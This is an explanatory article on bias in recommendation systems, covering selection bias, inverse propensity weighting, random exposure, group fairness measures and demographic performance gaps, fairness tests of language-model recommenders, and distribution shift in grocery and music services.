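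Suppose that one winter, stylists send a sweater to 4,000 clients and 2,400 keep it. They send shorts to only 50 clients, all of whom have written that they are going on a cruise, and 40 keep them. The success rates are 60% for the sweater and 80% for the shorts. Both rates are correct, but a model trained on them ranks shorts above sweaters even for clients who are spending January at home. The training data contains no record of such a client returning shorts, because stylists never sent them any.

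In practice the stylists caught the error, but according to Zielnicki, they spent a fair share of their time looking through items that plainly didn't suit the client.

The obvious remedy is to estimate how clients would respond to an item that nobody had hand-picked for them. The Heckman correction, a method from economics, first models which items get selected, then uses that model to adjust the predicted response for unrecorded reasons behind the selection. Stitch Fix's data scientists tried corrections of this kind, but Zielnicki reports that the corrections never produced the results the team had thought possible.

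Zielnicki admits that it is hard to be sure why, and offers a parable about a beautiful blouse that fits hardly anyone. Stylists can't resist it. Beside it hangs a plain blouse, which they send only when they have good reason to think it will suit the client. With invented figures:

| | Clients who keep it when a stylist chooses it | Clients who would keep it if everybody received it |
|---|---|---|
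| Beautiful blouse | 40% | 35% |
| Plain blouse | 60% | 30% |

The uncorrected algorithm ranks by the first column and puts the plain blouse on top, which steers the stylist away from the beautiful blouse they are tempted to send. The corrected algorithm ranks by the second column, so the beautiful blouse comes out on top, the stylist gladly sends it, and fewer clients keep what they receive.

If this explanation is right, the correction estimated something Stitch Fix didn't need to know. A stylist was always going to make the final choice, so the useful quantity was the chance of success given that choice. A website that displays its top-ranked items directly has no stylist to remove the shorts, so the second column matters more there. This explanation is only a conjecture, though, and the corrections may also have failed because the log contained too few cases of stylists sending unlikely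 items.

Stitch Fix later trained a second model to learn which sets of items stylists tend to put together. The company used it to pre-fill a box, adjusted towards the client's tastes, for the stylist to edit. Zielnicki notes that the adjustment has to stay small, because the estimates of what clients like hold only for boxes similar to those stylists have sent before.

### The inverse-propensity estimator

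When a system does record some outcomes for every kind of item, inverse propensity weighting can correct for the uneven coverage. For a model's average error over all pairs of people and items, the estimator that Schnabel and colleagues use is

estimated error = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of (*e* ÷ *p*) over the recorded pairs

where *N* is the number of all pairs, recorded or not, *e* is the model's error on a pair and *p* is the propensity of that pair. A pair with propensity *p* enters the sum with probability *p* and then contributes *e* ÷ *p*, so on average it contributes *p* × (*e* ÷ *p*) = *e*, exactly as if every pair had been recorded.

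Suppose a service shows one film to a random 500 of 1,000 people and another to a random 20, and everyone who sees a film rates it. The model's predicted ratings are off by an average of 0.5 stars for the first film and 1.5 stars for the second.

| | Propensity | Ratings | Sum of errors | Sum of errors ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film shown often | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Film shown rarely | 0.02 | 20 | 30 | 1,500 |
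| Total | | 520 | 280 | 2,000 |

The plain average over the recorded ratings is 280 ÷ 520, or 0.54 stars, which makes the model look almost as good across both films as it is on the first. The weighted estimate is 2,000 ÷ 2,000, or 1 star, the true average for the two films.

The result depends on knowing the propensities. If the builders believe that the second film's propensity is 0.04 instead of 0.02, its weighted errors fall to 750 and the estimate falls to 0.63 stars. That is badly wrong, but still closer to the truth than the plain average. Schnabel and colleagues also found in their simulations that weighting with poor propensity estimates was never worse than not weighting.

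On real data, their gains varied a lot. Using the Yahoo ratings, they trained a model on songs people had chosen to rate and tested it on randomly selected songs. Weighting reduced the model's average error from 1.15 to 0.81 stars, with propensities estimated from a small part of the ratings of random songs. They also asked 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Here the researchers estimated the propensities from recorded traits, such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, without using any random ratings. Weighting reduced the error only from 0.92 to 0.86 stars. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the source of the propensities may not explain the smaller gain.

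Very small propensities make the estimate unstable even when the builders know them exactly. If the service shows the second film to only two of the 1,000 people, each of their ratings counts 500 times. The estimate for both films together is then 0.5 stars if the model happens to be off by 0 stars for one of those two people and 1 star for the other, but 1.75 stars if it is off by 3 stars for both people.

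Netflix deals with both problems in production. Part of its system chooses items partly at random and logs the probability of each choice, so the propensities don't have to be estimated later. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, use these probabilities to estimate how much engagement the service would lose without a particular row of titles on the home page. They treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so no record has a weight above 10,000, and they ignore rows with fewer than 100 observations. They also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by a fixed number, which makes the estimates steadier but adds a small bias.

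Netflix had also removed rows in 11 A/B tests and measured the actual loss. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in those losses. This strongly supports the method where a company has logged its own probabilities and has plenty of data for each row, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate for the rows that had fewer than 100 observations.

Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being shown, just as it can't correct for people who never answer a survey. If the service never shows the second film, the film adds nothing to the sum, so the formula counts the model's error on it as zero. The estimate for the two films drops to 500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.25 stars. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives 0.5 stars, but this assumes the model's error is the same on the unseen film as on the other. The same problem arises with shorts for clients who stay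 at home in winter.

### Showing a few items at random

A company can give every item some chance of being shown by occasionally recommending one at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset that Kuaishou collected this way. For two weeks the company inserted randomly chosen videos into people's feeds and recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

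Kuaishou has since made random videos a permanent part of its app, according to *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each time the system produces a list of videos, there is a small fixed chance that it inserts one drawn from the entire pool of candidates, all equally likely, at a random position. This video skips all the ranking steps, and the company stores users' responses to it separately from the main log.

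The random responses are too few to train a large model from scratch, so Kuaishou trains two connected models. The first learns from the main log. The second learns to predict responses to the random videos, and part of its input is what the first has learned about the person and the video. Training also pulls the second model's internal representation of an example towards the first's, but only where the first predicts that example better. Kuaishou then uses the second model's predictions to choose what people see. Zhang and colleagues report that in live tests this raised long-term engagement and widened the range of people's interests.

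Choosing at random from a shortlist has a different effect from choosing at random from the whole collection. *Random Isn't Always Fair*, by Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter (2022), gives an example with ten users and ten producers of content. The retrieval step finds four candidates for each user, and each user looks only at the first. If the system ranks each shortlist by relevance, every producer gets one view. But one producer, J, is on all ten shortlists, usually in last place. If the system shuffles each shortlist instead, J has a one-in-four chance of being first for each user and can expect 2.5 views, while six of the others drop to 0.75.

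This can happen when a service fills up short lists with popular items. A company that randomises only after retrieval therefore has to include an item's chance of being retrieved in its propensity, and it still learns nothing about items that its retrieval programs never pick.

Randomising whole lists would also annoy people. *ACT* (2025) describes a gentler method, which places two random candidates in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. Builders can then compare ranking formulas by checking how people responded to whichever of the two items each formula would have put first. The candidates come from a pool that earlier steps have narrowed, so the method tests ranking but not retrieval.

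How much random recommendations harm users depends on how often the company shows them. *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes their use at TikTok, where they typically affect fewer than one request in 1,000. Dong and colleagues warn that a large share would harm the service, because random videos ignore what people like. But when TikTok went from no random recommendations to 0.02%, the time people spent in the app each day rose by a statistically significant amount, and they suggest this is because random videos help people discover new interests. They don't give the size of the increase, and any increase is surprising when the change affects only one request in 5,000, so the result is better evidence that a tiny share does no harm than that it does good.

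Other services can't experiment as freely. A poor video wastes a few seconds of someone's time, but a shop that sends out random clothes has to pay for the returns. Wang and colleagues note that random assignment is not possible in some fields, such as medicine.

Random exposure also reaches only the people who use the service. *When Category Means Move* (2026) compares the random and ordinary recommendations in Kuaishou's released data. To make the two sets comparable, it keeps only users and videos that appear in both, which leaves 12,472 people, about half of those with ordinary records. A further test of predictions for a later period selects people partly by whether they appear in the data, and the paper cautions that the result doesn't apply to absent users without further assumptions.

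### How random recommendations change measured fairness

Missing outcomes also affect whether a recommender looks fair to its suppliers. Dong and colleagues use a measure of supplier-side fairness that asks, for each group of creators, what share of the videos people would have liked the system actually recommended:

*U* = P(recommended | the person would like it, and its creator belongs to the group)

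The fairness penalty is the standard deviation of *U* across the groups divided by its mean, so it is zero when all groups do equally well.

In their example, a system has recommended 100 videos from each of two groups, and people liked all 200. The log would be the same in both of the following cases. If people would have liked none of the videos the system left out, *U* is 1 for both groups and the penalty is zero. If they would have liked 100 of the unseen videos by the first group but no others, *U* is ½ for that group and 1 for the other, and the penalty is 1/3. (Dong and colleagues print 2/3, which doesn't match the way they calculate the penalty elsewhere.)

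If a company counts unseen videos as disliked, every video it counts as liked is one that the system recommended, so *U* is always 1 and the penalty is always zero. The company would find the system perfectly fair whatever the system recommended. Predicting the missing labels with a model doesn't solve the problem either, because two models can agree on every recommended video and disagree about the rest.

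Random recommendations supply the missing part. Dong and colleagues calculate, for each group of creators, the share of ordinary recommendations that are both liked and by that group, and divide it by the same share among random recommendations. Suppose the figures are:

| | Young creators | Other creators |
|---|---|---|
| Liked videos, as a share of ordinary recommendations | 6% | 12% |
| Liked videos, as a share of random recommendations | 1% | 3% |
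| Ratio | 6 | 4 |

Relative to how many of each group's videos people would like, the system does 50% better for the young creators than for the other creators. The other creators account for twice as many liked recommendations in the ordinary log, but the random recommendations show that people would like three times as many of their videos as of the young creators'. With the ordinary log alone, the system would seem to favour the other creators. The mean of the two ratios is 5 and their standard deviation is 1, so the penalty is 20%.

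Dong and colleagues applied this to two weeks of TikTok data from Japan in April and May 2024, comparing creators aged 18 to 24 with all others. The young creators had the advantage. The penalty stayed below 11.1% every day, and significantly below it on all but one. A penalty of 11.1% corresponds to the "80% rule", under which the worse-off group's rate should be at least 80% of the better-off group's. When the researchers simulated a mild demotion of young creators' videos, the penalty fell. A stronger demotion raised the penalty because it gave the other creators the advantage.

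These figures depend on the label as well as on the random data. Dong and colleagues count a video as liked if the person did any of six things, including watching it to the end. If one group of creators makes shorter clips, people will finish more of them, so more of that group's videos will count as liked, even when videos are recommended at random.

Some fairness measures don't need random recommendations. A company can check whether two groups of creators get equal exposure per video by counting videos and exposures, though this ignores what people want to see. For user-side fairness, Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the share of recommendations that each group of users liked, which the company can calculate from its ordinary log. They argue that for almost every user, there are more unseen videos the user would like than the app has room to show, so the best possible share is 100%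 for every group.

A small random sample can still mislead if the company uses only its average. Suppose 900 users like half of the random videos they see, and 100 users with different tastes like a tenth of them. The average is 46%. If the builders adjust everybody's records to match that figure, their estimate for the smaller group will be more than four times the true rate. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the correction can stay biased for the worst-served group even when the sample estimates the overall average well. The builders could instead estimate a separate rate for each group, but a random sample of 1,000 responses spread evenly over these users would contain only about 100 from the smaller group, and about 10 of those would be positive.

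## People who are missing from the data or outnumbered in it

A random sample of recommendations may contain very few records from a small group of users. Such a group also has little influence on what the model learns, because ordinary training lowers the average error over all records and the group supplies only a small share of them, such as a tenth.

### How average error favours the larger group

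Suppose a film service has two groups of users. In the group that supplies 90% of the records, the probability that someone likes an action film is 0.8. In the group that supplies the other 10%, it is 0.2. If the model has nothing to tell the groups apart, it has to use a single estimate *m* for everyone. The average squared distance from the two preferences is

0.9 × (0.8 − *m*)² + 0.1 × (0.2 − *m*)²

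which is lowest at *m* = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Cross-entropy leads to the same value. The estimate misses the large group's preference by 0.06 and the small group's by 0.54.

The builders could give both groups the same total weight by counting each of the small group's records nine times. The best estimate is then 0.5, which is badly wrong for both groups, missing each one's preference by 0.3. The small group is better off than before, but the average squared distance over the original records rises from 0.032 to 0.09.

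A feature that separates the tastes works much better. If people who finished earlier action films are the ones who like them, the model can predict 0.8 for one group and 0.2 for the other. The weights then hardly matter, because each estimate depends only on its own group's records. Suppose the service also has comedies, which 60% of both groups like, and shows each person whichever kind of film has the higher estimate:

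| | Shown to the large group | Shown to the small group | Large group likes it | Small group likes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate, all records equal | action | action | 80% | 20% |
| One estimate, both groups equal | comedy | comedy | 60% | 60% |
| Separate estimates | action | comedy | 80% | 60% |

Most recommenders already have a feature of this kind, the person's own history. Collaborative filtering, the method used in most of the studies below, predicts what someone will like from the choices of people with similar records. A common version describes each person and each item with a short list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize the total error, so a short list may not capture a distinction that matters for only a tenth of the records.

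Separate estimates also require enough data from each group. With 1,000 records in the example, the small group's estimate uses 100 of them and has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for the large group.

A group can dominate the data by having more members, more active members, or both. *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Sonboli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for MovieLens 1M, a widely used set of film ratings from people who joined the site in 2000. After people and films with few ratings are removed, women make up 27.8% of the users. They rated an average of 156 films each, compared with 185 for men, so they supply only 24.5% of the ratings. Older users, roughly those over 45, make up 23.1% of the users and supply 19.3% of the ratings.

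### Absent, rarely recorded or misread

Being outnumbered isn't the only way to be badly represented. Suppose that three groups of people would each enjoy half of a service's documentaries, and that the service labels a film a success if the person finishes it:

| | Records | Success rate in the log | With ten times as much data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who never use the service | 0 | none | still none |
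| People who seldom use it | 20 | probably between 28% and 72% | probably between 43% and 57% |
| Parents whose children interrupt them | 10,000 | 30% | 30% |

More data helps only the people who seldom use the service. People who never use it have a propensity of zero, meaning they have no chance of appearing in the data, so the company has to recruit them or ask them what they want. Parents who are often interrupted while using the service have plenty of records, but the label counts an interruption as a dislike. They need a different label, because giving their records more weight would increase the effect of that error.

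People in different groups can be equally satisfied and still click differently or stay for different lengths of time. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey that the recommender researcher Michael Ekstrand co-wrote, describes this as a failure of measurement invariance. A company that compares groups by clicks may therefore find a gap in satisfaction that doesn't exist, or miss one that does.

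A gap can also come from what people ask for. The survey describes a 2017 audit of a search engine by Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues, which found that the engine served older users better than younger ones on all the audit's measures of satisfaction. When the researchers compared only searches of similar type and difficulty, the difference fell almost to zero. Younger people were apparently less satisfied because their searches were harder to answer. The survey argues that engineers can use this finding to decide which searches to work on, though it doesn't excuse the search engine. The comparison had to leave out searches with no close match in the other group, so if the worst results were among those, it would have missed them.

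### Film and music recommendations by age and gender

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, tested whether standard recommenders serve men and women, and people of different ages, equally well. They used film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm. In such tests, researchers hide some of each person's choices, train the recommender on the rest and check how high it ranks the hidden ones. The score they used, nDCG, gives a hidden item in place *k* a credit of 1 ÷ log₂(*k* + 1), so first place gets 1 and third place gets 0.5. The total is then divided by the highest possible total.

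The scores differed significantly between men and women, and in some cases between age groups. The differences only sometimes followed group size, and their direction varied, so a service can't assume that its largest group gets the best recommendations.

Ekstrand and colleagues found that differences in how many records each person had did not explain the gaps. But when they resampled the training data to contain equal numbers of men and women, the gaps shrank substantially, which suggests that the imbalance was partly responsible. Balancing the full MovieLens set this way means discarding about 2,600 men, because only 28% of its 6,040 people are women.

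A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations for women. If resampling lowered men's score from 0.25 to 0.20 and left women's at 0.20, the gap would close, but women's recommendations would be no better. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* recommends resampling as a way to find the causes of a gap, but doubts that a working service should discard data. One person's good recommendations normally take nothing from anyone else, so making them worse to close a gap is arguably unfair in itself.

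Reporting only one average, as is usual, can hide all this. *The demographics of cool: popularity and recommender performance for different groups*, a forerunner of the 2018 study, found that several methods were more accurate for the dominant groups, which raised the methods' overall scores without benefiting anyone else. In MovieLens, a gain of 0.05 for men alone would raise the average by 0.036.

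Four years later, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2022) repeated the comparison with a different collaborative filtering program. It used MovieLens and a Last.fm set of about 359,000 listeners, 67% of them men and 24% women, with no gender given for the rest. Men got better recommendations than women on both sites, measured by nDCG. The evidence is weaker for music, where the difference was not significant on either of the two other measures.

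The result for age was clearer. When Neophytou and colleagues divided the Last.fm listeners into age groups with about the same number of people in each, recommendations got steadily worse with age. But some groups are harder to serve than others, even with equal numbers, because they cover different age ranges. One group covers only ages 19 and 20, while the last covers everybody from 34 up, whose tastes are presumably more varied. A 20-year-old also benefits from the records of all the listeners aged 18 or 22.

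Listeners from countries with many users in the data got better recommendations. Sorting countries by national income did not produce the same trend, so the number of users seems to have mattered more than wealth.

Neophytou and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's nDCG from their age, gender, country and habits. The best predictor was how much the person had used the service, followed by how popular their choices were. Heavy use was not spread evenly. The researchers split the Last.fm listeners into seven bands by number of plays:

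| | In the lightest band | In the heaviest band |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or under | 11% | 17% |
| Aged 34 or over | 24% | 9% |
| Men | 13% | 16% |
| Women | 16% | 11% |

Light use may therefore explain part of the gaps, but it could also result from them. If a music service recommends badly to older listeners, they use it less, so it collects less data on them and its recommendations to them get worse. Two snapshots of old data can't separate cause from effect.

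People who give up can make a service look better. Recommendations scored higher for the lightest Last.fm users than for those who used it slightly more. Neophytou and colleagues suggest that disappointed listeners may return only for very mainstream music, which is easy to predict. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that new members name some favourite artists when they join and then play them.

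Research datasets also leave people out. MovieLens 1M includes only people who rated at least 20 films. Neophytou and colleagues removed Last.fm users with 40 or fewer artists, about a tenth of the total, and Li and colleagues removed anybody left with fewer than 25 ratings. There are good technical reasons for this, since testing a recommender involves hiding some of each person's choices. But the published gaps were measured on people with fairly long records, and those with short ones may fare worse.

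A recommender can also serve groups differently even when it finds their hidden items equally well. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) compared the popularity of the music recommended to each Last.fm user with the popularity of the music that user chose. Most of the recommenders they tested intensified popularity bias for women, who would therefore hear more hits than they usually chose themselves. Recommenders less prone to this were not necessarily less accurate, so at least some services could reduce it with little or no loss of accuracy.

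European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and a recommender can comply by asking people only about the most informative films. In simulations that started with 5% of the MovieLens training records, Li and colleagues found that this raised average quality faster than asking about random films. But they also found a trade-off between average quality and equal quality for different groups of users. Films chosen because they are informative about most people may be less informative about the rest.

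### The people in product pictures

A shop can help create an imbalance in its own log through its choice of models for product pictures. Wan and colleagues' study of ModCloth focused on these models. Plus-size shoppers wrote about a fifth of the reviews in the study. Of the 1,020 products, 838 were shown only on a small-size model and 182 on both a small-size and a plus-size model.

Plus-size shoppers wrote 7,038 reviews of the products shown only on small models, 10% fewer than the roughly 7,790 expected if the pictures had no connection with who buys. They also gave these products lower ratings. Wan and colleagues do not conclude that the pictures discouraged these shoppers, and the products may have differed in other ways. Both groups of shoppers reported a better fit for products shown on two models, so those clothes may have been better cut. Those products also received about 290 reviews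 each, compared with 46 for the others, perhaps because the shop paid for a second model only for clothes it expected to sell.

Electronics make a better test because products such as phone cases fit everyone. Wan and colleagues collected 1.3 million Amazon reviews of electronic products with people in their pictures, and used software to label those people as male or female. They guessed shoppers' gender from their clothing purchases, which was possible for only 11% of shoppers. Women wrote about 26,000 reviews of products pictured only with men, 8% fewer than expected if the gender pictured were unrelated to the buyer's gender. Women did not rate these products unusually low, which fits the idea that the pictures discouraged them from buying products they would have liked. However, the women who bought them anyway may have been the keenest.

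Standard recommenders reproduced the imbalance to some extent. Their accuracy was less clearly linked to the number of reviews on Amazon than on ModCloth, but on Amazon they still tended to be less accurate for combinations of shopper and picture that were rarer than expected, such as women with products pictured on men.

Wan and colleagues' correction adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = sum of (prediction − rating)² + α × (*V* ÷ *U*)

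Here *V* is the variance of the average error across combinations of shopper and picture, *U* is the variance of the errors within each combination, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the model's predictions are on average 0.3 stars too high for one combination and 0.3 too low for another of the same size, *V* is 0.09. If the averages are off by only 0.1 in each direction, *V* is 0.01. The method can add similar terms for shoppers alone and for pictures alone.

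This penalty would do nothing in the first film example, where the model gives both groups the same estimate. The estimate of 0.74 is 0.06 too low for one group and 0.54 too high for the other, so the errors differ by 0.6. The estimate of 0.5 is 0.3 too low for one and 0.3 too high for the other, which is also a difference of 0.6. Like separate estimates, the penalty works only if the model can tell the groups apart.

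The researchers compared it with simple reweighting, which gives rare combinations more influence. In the table, the gap is a statistic that is around 1 when average errors differ between combinations no more than they would by chance:

| | ModCloth: gap | Squared error | AUC | Amazon: gap | Squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 9.8 | 1.18 | 0.817 | 3.4 | 1.59 | 0.591 |
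| Reweighted | 8.4 | 1.29 | 0.852 | 2.8 | 1.62 | 0.594 |
| With the penalty | 1.7 | 1.20 | 0.818 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 0.766 |

Reweighting barely narrowed the gap and made the predicted ratings less accurate, much as expected from the arithmetic above, although it gave the best ranking on ModCloth. With the penalty, the remaining gaps were no longer statistically significant. The penalty also improved the Amazon ranking more than Wan and colleagues expected. They suggest that it steadied the training of a model with very few ratings per person.

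The penalty compares average errors, so it misses errors that cancel out. If half of the predictions for plus-size shoppers are a star too high and half are a star too low, their average error is zero, and the model would appear to treat them fairly even though its predictions were useless. The method also does not change the pictures, so if the pictures do keep people from buying, the next log will have the same imbalance.

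### Removing age and gender from what the model stores

A different approach is to stop the model from using demographic information. Leaving gender out of the input isn't enough, because viewing habits reveal it. Some builders therefore try to remove it from the model's internal representation of each person, which is a set of numbers the model computes. To check whether this worked, they train a second program to guess people's gender from those numbers. They hope for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

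Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, checked whether success on this test carries over to the recommendations. They used MovieLens and many artificial datasets. Two of their methods add films to a person's history or remove them until the representation no longer reveals the person's gender or age group. A third filters the representation directly. The researchers then tried to guess gender and age group from the 40 films the model recommended, for example by using the share of women in each film's audience.

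Removing the information made the recommendations to different groups more alike, but the test on the representation was a poor guide to how much. On MovieLens, the recommendations revealed almost nothing about people's groups once the AUC for the representation had fallen to about 0.6, so removing more information would probably have made the recommendations less accurate for no benefit. Two methods with the same AUC for their representations could also produce recommendations that revealed different amounts. On MovieLens, one of the methods that edit people's histories had to remove more information than the filtering method to get the same result, but the filtering method had to remove more on artificial data with milder differences between groups.

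Vassøy and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies reported a perfect 0.5. Those studies usually tested their models on people in the training data, and a model can learn to hide the gender of each of those people individually. When models were tested on new people, the best result on MovieLens was about 0.6.

A recommender that ignores gender can still give men and women different lists. Suppose it recommends the most popular films to everybody but skips those a person has already seen. If 60% of men and 20% of women have seen a popular war film, it can recommend the film to at most 40% of men and 80% of women.

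It is harder to say whether more similar recommendations are fairer. In the film example, the model can recommend comedies to the small group only because it has information that separates the two groups. Without that information, the estimate goes back to 0.74 and everyone gets action films. Vassøy and colleagues say that their aim suits cases where the data exaggerate how much groups differ, as records of traditionally male or female occupations may do. They suggest that where tastes really differ, equally good recommendations may be a better goal than similar ones. The electronics data fall somewhere between these cases, since nobody knows how much of the difference the pictures caused.

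### Language models that are told who is asking

Chatbots and other language models can recommend books or jobs without any log of a service's users, because they learned about books and jobs from text, much of it from the web. Researchers test them by writing the same request twice, with the same viewing history, and changing only a word or two about the person. Any difference between the two lists must then come from what those words say about the person, from the change in wording itself, or from chance.

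*HALF* (2025) measured how much such lists overlapped with the list for a person whose gender, ethnicity and age were not stated. It divided the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one of them. Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3 a little over 0.3. For lists of ten items, 0.5 means that about three of the ten have changed, though *HALF* calls Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 stable. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.22 to 0.25 when the request described the person as a minor. It may be right to give a child a different list, so this score alone doesn't show unfairness.

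*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of freely downloadable models on books, films and games. The researchers added a sentence such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man" to people's real histories and compared the two resulting lists of ten recommendations, giving more weight to the top places. On a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (nothing in common), most results were between 0.40 and 0.98. Race had the largest effect, and with Mistral-7B the film lists differed by 0.983.

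Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much a harmless change of wording would alter the list. A small model that picks ten titles from everything in its training data might produce a different ten if the request included an irrelevant detail, such as the weather. A changed list can also be just as good. Lu and colleagues measured how well the lists matched a person's favourite genres, and the largest gap they found was 0.289, with a spread of 0.283.

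*Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked three models to recommend universities and scored the answers by the student's stated gender. On its combined score, Gemma did best for men, Mistral for women and Llama for transgender students. These rankings may be due to chance, because the differences were mostly a few hundredths of a point or less and the models' settings made their answers partly random.

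Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, removed that source of chance and also measured quality. They gave three small models the job applications of 300 people and scored the job titles the models suggested against other titles the same people had applied for. Replacing "this user" with "him", "her" or "them" made almost no difference to the score. Descriptions that hint at age made a larger difference. Describing the user as a parent of young children lowered Mistral's score from 0.393 to 0.324.

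The test's design may explain part of this fall. Each person appeared in turn as a student, a parent, a professional and a senior citizen, so most of the descriptions were false. A model that used true descriptions sensibly would lose accuracy when given false ones. Still, the request included the person's own applications, which should have counted for more than a stereotype.

These tests would also miss the problem that Ekstrand and colleagues looked for. A language model's recommendations could be unaffected by a reader's gender and still be worse for women, if its training text contains less about the books women like. Changing one word in the request would not reveal this, so researchers would have to compare the recommendations with the books women and men choose.

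Since these models follow instructions, the easiest fix is to ask them to be fair. Rotar and colleagues tried three such instructions. One made Llama's job suggestions 74% less uneven between age descriptions on one measure. But all three made Gemma's job suggestions more uneven between "him", "her" and "them", raising the gap from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180. The models sometimes overcorrected and recommended mainly news about women to a reader described as "her".

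Changing the model's internal state can also backfire. Lu and colleagues used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it runs, to make its representations of differently described people more similar. The difference between the representations fell by a factor of up to eight, but the recommended lists moved further apart in every condition they tested. Vassøy and colleagues had better results with recommenders trained for the purpose on viewing records, so the failure may be specific to steering a language model that has already been trained.

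## Changing seasons, new products and the recommender's own influence

A log that covers every group of customers fairly can still be a poor guide to what they want now, because it records past behavior. Since the log was collected, a university may have opened nearby, a new phone may have made last year's phone cases useless, or summer may have ended. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. The recommender causes some of this shift itself, through the feedback loop.

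### Different customers or different wants

Each record pairs some circumstances (who visited, what the shop offered, at what price) with an outcome, and

P(circumstances and outcome) = P(circumstances) × P(outcome | circumstances)

The mix of visitors can change while each group's buying rate stays the same, or the reverse. Suppose 80% of a shop's visitors are homeowners, who buy a desk lamp on 5% of visits, and 20% are students, who buy one on 10%. The average is 6%. Then the university opens, students become half of the visitors, and the average rises to 7.5%. A model that uses student status as an input needs no correction, because the 5% and 10% rates still hold. Without that input, it will keep predicting 6%, but the shop can fix this by counting each student's old records 2.5 times and each homeowner's 0.625 times.

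A change in the products a shop sells works much the same way. If the shop adds twenty cheap lamps to an expensive range, a model that has learned how price affects sales may still predict each lamp's sales correctly, as long as its training data included similar prices.

Suppose instead that the homeowners start working from home and buy the lamp on 10% of visits. The people, the lamp and the price haven't changed, but the homeowners now want the lamp more. The shop can't learn this from last year's records, however it weights them, so it needs new ones.

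What a shop records partly determines which of the two changes it faces. Coats sell well in December and badly in July. If a model ignores the date, the drop looks like customers losing interest in coats. A model that uses the month and has at least a full year of data can treat July as a different set of circumstances that its data already includes.

### Grocery shopping in spring 2020

The pandemic changed what people wanted faster than most models could adapt. Instacart, an American grocery service, sends people to shops to collect customers' online orders, and uses a model to estimate how likely they are to find each product in each shop. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, the chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, says that the share of ordered items found fell by nearly 30% at the beginning of March 2020. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I.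 and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a metric of how many items are found fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March, and had recovered to about 85% by June. That is a drop of about a third before the recovery, so the two accounts roughly agree, though Vanian also describes the metric as a measure of the model's accuracy.

Instacart responded by training on more recent data. Schaaf says the model went from using the past 30 days of data to using a week or even three days, while Vanian says it went from "several weeks" to "up to ten days". Both say the company began running the model every hour. Schaaf says this doubled how often it ran, but Vanian says it had previously run every three hours.

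A shorter window makes the estimate noisier. Suppose people look for flour in one shop ten times a day. They found it 90% of the time until five days ago, when the rate dropped to 50%. The average over 30 days is 83%, which is badly out of date. The average over three days should be near 50%, but it rests on only 30 attempts and has a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the longer window. If the rate had stayed steady all month, the longer window would be the better choice.

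The availability model affects what customers see, even though it doesn't recommend anything, because Instacart began removing products from its search results when they were probably out of stock. Schaaf mentions that customers looking for baking yeast in early April might not have found it listed. A hidden product also gets few orders, so Instacart may be slow to learn that the yeast is back unless the shop reports its stock.

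Smaller disruptions followed, including floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula. In a later account, Instacart says its models respond slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations first. The company now also adjusts the in-stock probability below which it treats a product as unavailable. Raising that threshold from, say, 60% to 80% requires no retraining, but it hides more products that are actually on the shelf.

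### How fast a music model goes out of date

Most change is slower than this. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders*, which came out of an internship at Spotify, measures it in ten years of music and podcast listening by about 10,000 people. In *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), the researchers trained a model on everything up to the start of 2022, then tested it on later listening without updating it:

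| Time since training | nDCG compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 97% |
| 1 month | 92% |
| 1 year | 88% |
| 3 years | 69% |

The model lost more accuracy in the first month than in the following eleven. The researchers list several possible causes, including new releases, the seasons, changes in routine such as commuting, and new tastes, but don't separate their effects. The model identifies each track only by a number, so it can't have learned anything about tracks released after its training. New releases may therefore explain much of the decline, even if people's tastes hardly changed.

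Retraining on all the new data would be expensive for a large service, so the researchers tried updating the model every six months with only a fifth of the new data. A random fifth recovered 38% as much of the lost accuracy as training on all the new data after one year, and 42% as much after three. A carefully chosen fifth raised these figures to 72% and 78%. To choose it, the researchers calculated how each listening history would change the model's parameters, favoured histories whose effect resembled that of the latest month's listening, and avoided picking many similar ones.

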